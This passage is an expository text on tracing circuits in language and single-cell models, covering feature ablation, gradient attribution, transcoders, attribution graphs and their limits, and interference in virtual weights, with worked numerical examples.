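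Kendiukhov used only 20 cells to limit computation. With so few cells, a target whose response just varies around zero would pass both criteria about 2% of the time, assuming a normal distribution. That could produce about 80 false edges per source at layer 17, where the actual average was 63. However, the 30 labelled layer-5 features in the earlier experiment averaged 62 edges to layer 17 with 200 cells, where chance would produce almost none. So false edges are probably not the main explanation.

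Ablating every feature one at a time can still miss edges when one feature compensates for the loss of another. Suppose the activation of $t$ is the larger of the activations of $u$ and $v$, which are both 1. Ablating either one alone leaves $t$ at 1, so neither seems to have an edge to $t$, even though ablating both lowers $t$ to 0.

Kendiukhov looked for redundancy by ablating related features together. He chose eight sets of three features, ablated every combination within each set in 200 cells, and measured the features at layer 17. Removing two features had on average 0.74 of the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had about 0.59. He concludes that the model is highly redundant. But overlapping effects are different from hidden edges, as some small circuits show, including the "and" and "or" circuits described earlier. In each of them, $u$ and $v$ start with an activation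 of 1:

| How $t$ responds | Drop in $t$ without $u$ | Drop without $v$ | Drop without both | Joint drop ÷ sum of separate drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $u$ and $v$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Needs both (constant −1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough (constant −0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Takes the larger of the two | 0 | 0 | 1 | Undefined (sum is 0) |

Single ablations miss the edges only in the last row, where the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. Kendiukhov found this pattern in only 7 of 5,000 cases, so there is little sign in these eight sets that features compensate for each other in a way that hides their edges. In 94.1% of cases the joint effect was smaller than the sum, which is compatible with single ablations having found the edges.

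Kendiukhov also infers that the model has no logical gates that need several of these features at once, because he found almost no joint effects larger than the sum of the separate effects. The second row of the table contradicts this inference. If $t$ needs both $u$ and $v$, removing either one eliminates the whole response, so removing the other as well adds nothing and the joint effect is smaller than the sum.

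The ratios may not be evidence of redundancy if the effects are in units of Cohen's $d$, as in the rest of the tracing work. Suppose that removing $u$ lowers $t$ by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across cells, and that removing $v$ has an independent effect of the same size and spread. Each effect has a $d$ of 1, ignoring the sign. If the two changes simply add, the joint change has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so its $d$ is 1.41, which is 0.71 of the sum. For three such features the ratio is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. These ratios are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59, although the example contains no redundancy.

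Ablating features one at a time can also miss edges when the effects are additive but each is below the threshold. If four near-duplicate features each supply a quarter of the input to $t$, removing one might not change $t$ enough to register, even though removing all four would switch it off. This may be common, because SAEs often divide a concept among several features with similar decoder directions. A researcher could use decoder cosine to find such features, then ablate them as a group to test whether there is an edge.

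## Tracing circuits with attribution

Ablating features one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each feature. Attribution methods instead estimate the effects of ablation from gradients or weights, and can cover thousands of features in a single run. Unlike decoder cosine similarity, they account for what the later feature's encoder detects.

### Gradients in place of ablations

Marks and colleagues estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to a number $m$ computed from the model's output. For the prompt "The teacher", $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". The researchers also run the model on "The teachers" and record each feature's activation there. A feature's effect is the change in $m$ on "The teacher" when its activation $a$ switches to the value it has on "The teachers". Measuring this exactly would again take one run per feature, so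 they use the slope of $m$:

$$\text{effect of } a \;\approx\; \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\big(a_{\text{teachers}} - a_{\text{teacher}}\big).$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature. Suppose a feature for singular nouns has activation 4 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and the slope is −0.3. The estimated effect is $-0.3 \times (0 - 4) = 1.2$, so changing the activation from 4 to 0 would push the model towards "are".

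The estimate is inaccurate when a threshold lies between the two activations. In the "and" circuit described earlier, the estimated drop in $t$ from removing $u$ is 1, but $t$ falls by only 0.5. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope over several points between the two activations. With $v$ fixed at 1, the slope of $t$ is 0 when $u$ is below 0.5 and 1 when $u$ is above it. Marks and colleagues use ten points, which here would be 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9. Four of them are above 0.5, so the estimated drop becomes 0.4. In Pythia-70M, the single-slope estimate was usually accurate but sometimes underestimated effects, mainly in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream.

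An edge from $u$ to $t$ gets the product of two slopes and a change in activation:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial t}\,\frac{\partial t}{\partial u}\,\Delta u .$$

The edge is therefore large only if $u$ affects $t$ and $t$ affects the output. Kendiukhov's ablation edges in Geneformer required only an effect on $t$.

For residual-stream features in neighbouring layers, $\partial t/\partial u$ combines what the stream carries forward with what the attention and MLP layers compute from $u$. Marks and colleagues subtract the effects that pass through features of those layers. For example, if the total slope is 0.9, and $u$ raises an MLP feature by 0.8 per unit, and that feature raises $t$ by 0.5 per unit, then the path through the MLP feature accounts for $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ of the slope, leaving 0.5. They also treat the SAE error terms as nodes, so the subtraction should cover everything those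 layers add, leaving only the write-and-read product $e_t \cdot d_u$. The subtraction separates persistence from computation, which matching decoder directions can't do.

### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues set every feature outside it to its average value and measure how much of the model's behaviour survives. If $m(C)$ is the average result with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ the result for the full model, and $m(\emptyset)$ the result with everything set to its average, then

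$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)} .$$

If these values are 2, 3 and 0.5, the faithfulness is $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$. Completeness is tested by removing the circuit and calculating the same ratio for the rest of the model. This ratio should be near 0. Both tests are necessary because, if either of two mechanisms is enough for a task, a circuit containing just one can score 1 for faithfulness, but so can the rest of the model.

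On held-out sentences testing subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. Removing a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the performance, while the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons. The 2026 paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenges any general conclusion from this contrast.

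The scores also need qualification. The researchers left the first two layers intact, because features there respond to specific words that may not appear in the held-out sentences. The circuits also include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector rather than a single activation, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuit that Marks and colleagues describe in detail, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

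More importantly, both tests remove nodes rather than edges, so they don't show which features drive which. A circuit with the right features but the wrong edges between them would get the same scores as the correct circuit.

Marks and colleagues also tested the method in practice. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then reviewed the features with large estimated effects and removed those that seemed to be about gender. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This is good evidence that attribution finds features that matter, but the result doesn't depend on the edges between features.

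### Replacing the MLP

Even an accurate gradient edge describes only one input, because the slopes of the MLP's neurons change with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. This result doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

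Their solution is a transcoder, which has the same form as an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |h_j| .$$

Here $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output. Each feature's encoder reads what enters the MLP, and its decoder writes part of what comes out. The nonlinear step is now inside the feature, so the path between two transcoder features no longer has to pass through the MLP's neurons. For features at the same token, the direct contribution of $u$ to the pre-activation of $t$ is

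$$h_u\,(e_t \cdot d_u).$$

The activation $h_u$ depends on the input, but the product in brackets doesn't. This product is the virtual weight derived earlier, except that it now covers links that would have to be traced through an MLP if we used SAEs. Training also puts less pressure on a transcoder than on a residual-stream SAE to learn copies of earlier features, since a transcoder only has to reconstruct what the MLP adds. Its encoder vectors should therefore be less constrained to point away from earlier features and more able to respond to them.

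Replacing the MLP doesn't seem to make features harder to interpret. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. A feature's encoder direction can also show which tokens activate it, without any input text. Multiplying one GPT-2 feature's encoder direction by every token's embedding gave the highest scores to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same approach to single-cell models like those Kendiukhov studied.

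*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extends the method with the cross-layer transcoder used for the Dallas example. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For a given prompt, the researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add back its reconstruction errors, so that the outputs match the original model's exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the scaling factors, which normalise the stream before a layer reads it. Both keep the values they had on that prompt. The direct effect of one feature's activation on another's pre-activation is then exactly linear. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features, input tokens, errors and possible outputs. Its edges represent direct effects, so a path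 through other features appears as separate edges.

### One edge in numbers

Suppose $u$ writes $(0.5, 0.2)$ at its own layer and $(0.3, 0.4)$ at the next, a total of $(0.8, 0.6)$. A later feature $t$ at the same token has encoder direction $(0.5, 1)$ and decoder direction $(0.6, -0.8)$. The virtual weight from $u$ to $t$ is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1$. If $u$ is active with strength 2 and we ignore normalisation, the edge from $u$ to $t$ is 2. The decoder cosine is 0, because $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$.

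The pre-activation of $t$ is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. If $u$ contributes 2, an input token 0.7, another feature −0.4 and an error node 0.5, the total is 2.8. The features in *Circuit Tracing* use JumpReLU, which passes the pre-activation on unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. With a threshold of 1, $t$ has an activation of 2.8. Removing $u$ lowers the pre-activation to 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 2.8 to zero even though the edge from $u$ is only 2. The effect of an ablation therefore depends on the threshold as well as the edges.

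If $t$ is at a later token, $u$ can affect it only through attention. Suppose a single head after both of $u$'s writes gives the earlier token an attention weight of 0.25, and its output weights swap the two coordinates. The head turns $(0.8, 0.6)$ into $(0.6, 0.8)$, whose inner product with $(0.5, 1)$ is 1.1. The edge is $2 \times 0.25 \times 1.1 = 0.55$. On another prompt, the head might give that token no weight, and the edge would disappear even though the directions are the same.

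Decoder cosine would miss both edges. The virtual weight's sign also distinguishes excitation from inhibition. But the virtual weight requires a transcoder, which takes a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version.

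### Checking the edges by intervention

An attribution graph describes a version of the model with its MLPs replaced, and this version may compute the same output in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model.

On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and measured the effect on downstream features. They compared these effects with the graph's estimate of each feature's influence on the others, summed over all paths between them. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph was a fairly good guide to which effects would be large. The comparison used absolute values, so it didn't test whether the graph predicted the sign of each effect.

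Part of that agreement may be automatic. Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention patterns stay fixed, because the intervention measures the same inner product that defined the edge. The informative predictions concern indirect effects. If the graph shows $A$ exciting $B$ and $B$ exciting $C$, suppressing $A$ will weaken $B$ almost by construction, but might not weaken $C$.

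The researchers made the same changes in the original model and in the replacement, and compared the resulting shifts in activations. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. Long chains in a graph are therefore less reliable than short ones.

The case studies provide coarser evidence. For the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing features for a final digit of 6 weakened the features that compute the last digit of the answer but left those for its approximate size mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing the 9 gave 91, though the same reasoning predicts 92. Experiments like this support the existence of the main pathways, but they usually change whole groups of features at once, often by making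 their activations negative. The researchers also tend to report the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect, which makes a success easier to find.

### What the graphs leave out

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced a version of the method for open-weight models, says that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. The most obvious gap is reconstruction error, which was 21.7% (normalised) for the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder, with 30 million features. An error node can influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what caused the error. If a fifth of every node's input came from errors, only about half of the influence along a three-step chain would trace back to known sources, since $0.8^3 = 0.51$. In the graph for an obfuscated malware request, almost all the nodes on the obfuscated words were errors, so the researchers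 couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

Freezing attention also hides why the model attends to particular tokens. Given a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction, but not that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows information moving from option B to the answer, but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

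The graphs also leave out inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. When the suppression succeeds, the suppressed features don't appear in the graph, although their inactivity may be why the model answers. Comparing a familiar name with an invented one can reveal them, but only if the researcher already suspects they matter.

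A cross-layer transcoder can omit steps that the model actually performs. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in layer 1. The simpler graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model does amplify the signal layer by layer.

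Many features in a graph do nearly the same thing, so the researchers group them by hand. They tried to automate this by clustering decoder vectors and by clustering the graph's connections, but neither method produced all the groupings they needed. In the acronym example, where the model abbreviates "National Digital Analytics Group", three features for "digital" belong together because the word begins with D. Their decoder directions may reflect much more about the word than its first letter, and a different prompt could call for a different grouping.

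### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph describes a single prompt, and its features may not appear in the graph for another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. The model could still have a general mechanism for saying "during", but no single feature represents it.

Circuits for different tasks sometimes share features. In Pythia-70M, the circuit for the "athlete" sentences and the one for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" share more than 85% of their features. Comparing graphs this way requires choosing the tasks in advance. Virtual weights appear to avoid this requirement because they are the same on every input.

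Millions of features share a stream with far fewer dimensions, so many pairs have sizeable virtual weights by accident, a problem called interference. Suppose the stream has 2,304 dimensions and $t$ has a million possible sources, of which ten are real, each with a cosine of 0.08 between its decoder and $t$'s encoder. If the other directions are random, about 60 unrelated features will exceed 0.08 by chance. These do little harm on a single prompt, where most of them are inactive and contribute nothing, but they outnumber the real sources in a list of weights alone. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding this problem was their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

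Ameisen and colleagues reduce interference by combining the virtual weight $V_{ut} = e_t \cdot d_u$ with how the features activate on real text. Their target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is

$$\text{TWERA}_{ut} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_t h_u]}{\mathbb{E}[h_t]}\, V_{ut} .$$

The fraction is the average activation of $u$, giving more weight to tokens where $t$ is strongly active. Four invented sources for the same target show what this does:

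| Source | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active with $t$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Often active with $t$ | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Active with $t$ and usually very strong | 0.02 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Always switches $t$ off | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA correctly removes the link that never operates. It also avoids the main weakness of co-activation measures such as PMI, because it gives a score of zero to two features that fire together for a common reason if one writes nothing that the other reads. But it can rank a tiny weight first when the source feature's activation is usually very strong. It also gives zero to the most effective form of inhibition, in which $u$ always switches $t$ off, because the two features are never active together.

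TWERA made the connections of a feature for saying the name of a game much easier to interpret. The researchers also examined the raw virtual weights of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. Even among the top millionth of positive weights, a substantial share connected features that never fired together. This is a good reason not to infer a circuit from the largest weights, though it doesn't prove interference, since a rare combination might not occur in the sample.

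Virtual weights are also easier to interpret when the inputs are restricted. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of 10,000 sums, and most of the virtual weights between them then made sense. Features for the digits of the two numbers feed "lookup" features, such as one for a 6 plus a 9, which feed features for sums ending in 5. The intermediate step is necessary because the edges are linear. If a feature's pre-activation simply adds a contribution from each number, its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also fire for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. Detecting "the sum is 5" in general thus takes more than one layer of features, and the virtual weights show how the layers connect.

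In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) test individual weights more directly. Their transformer has one layer and 2.9 million parameters, which expand to about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

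To find the weights that matter, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each one changes the model's output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Removing the 70% with the smallest effects raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (natural-logarithm units), compared with a training loss of about 3.33. Choosing which weights to remove by their raw size did far more damage. Large virtual weights can still be informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones promote parts of Chinese characters and improve predictions.

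But the circuit is still large after interference is removed. Keeping 30% of the virtual weights leaves about 99 million, over 30 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights helped on average, most of them only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total benefit, or about 8 million connections in a one-layer model. They suspect that a sparser description would require different units from the tokens and features they used, rather than a better way of ranking the connections.
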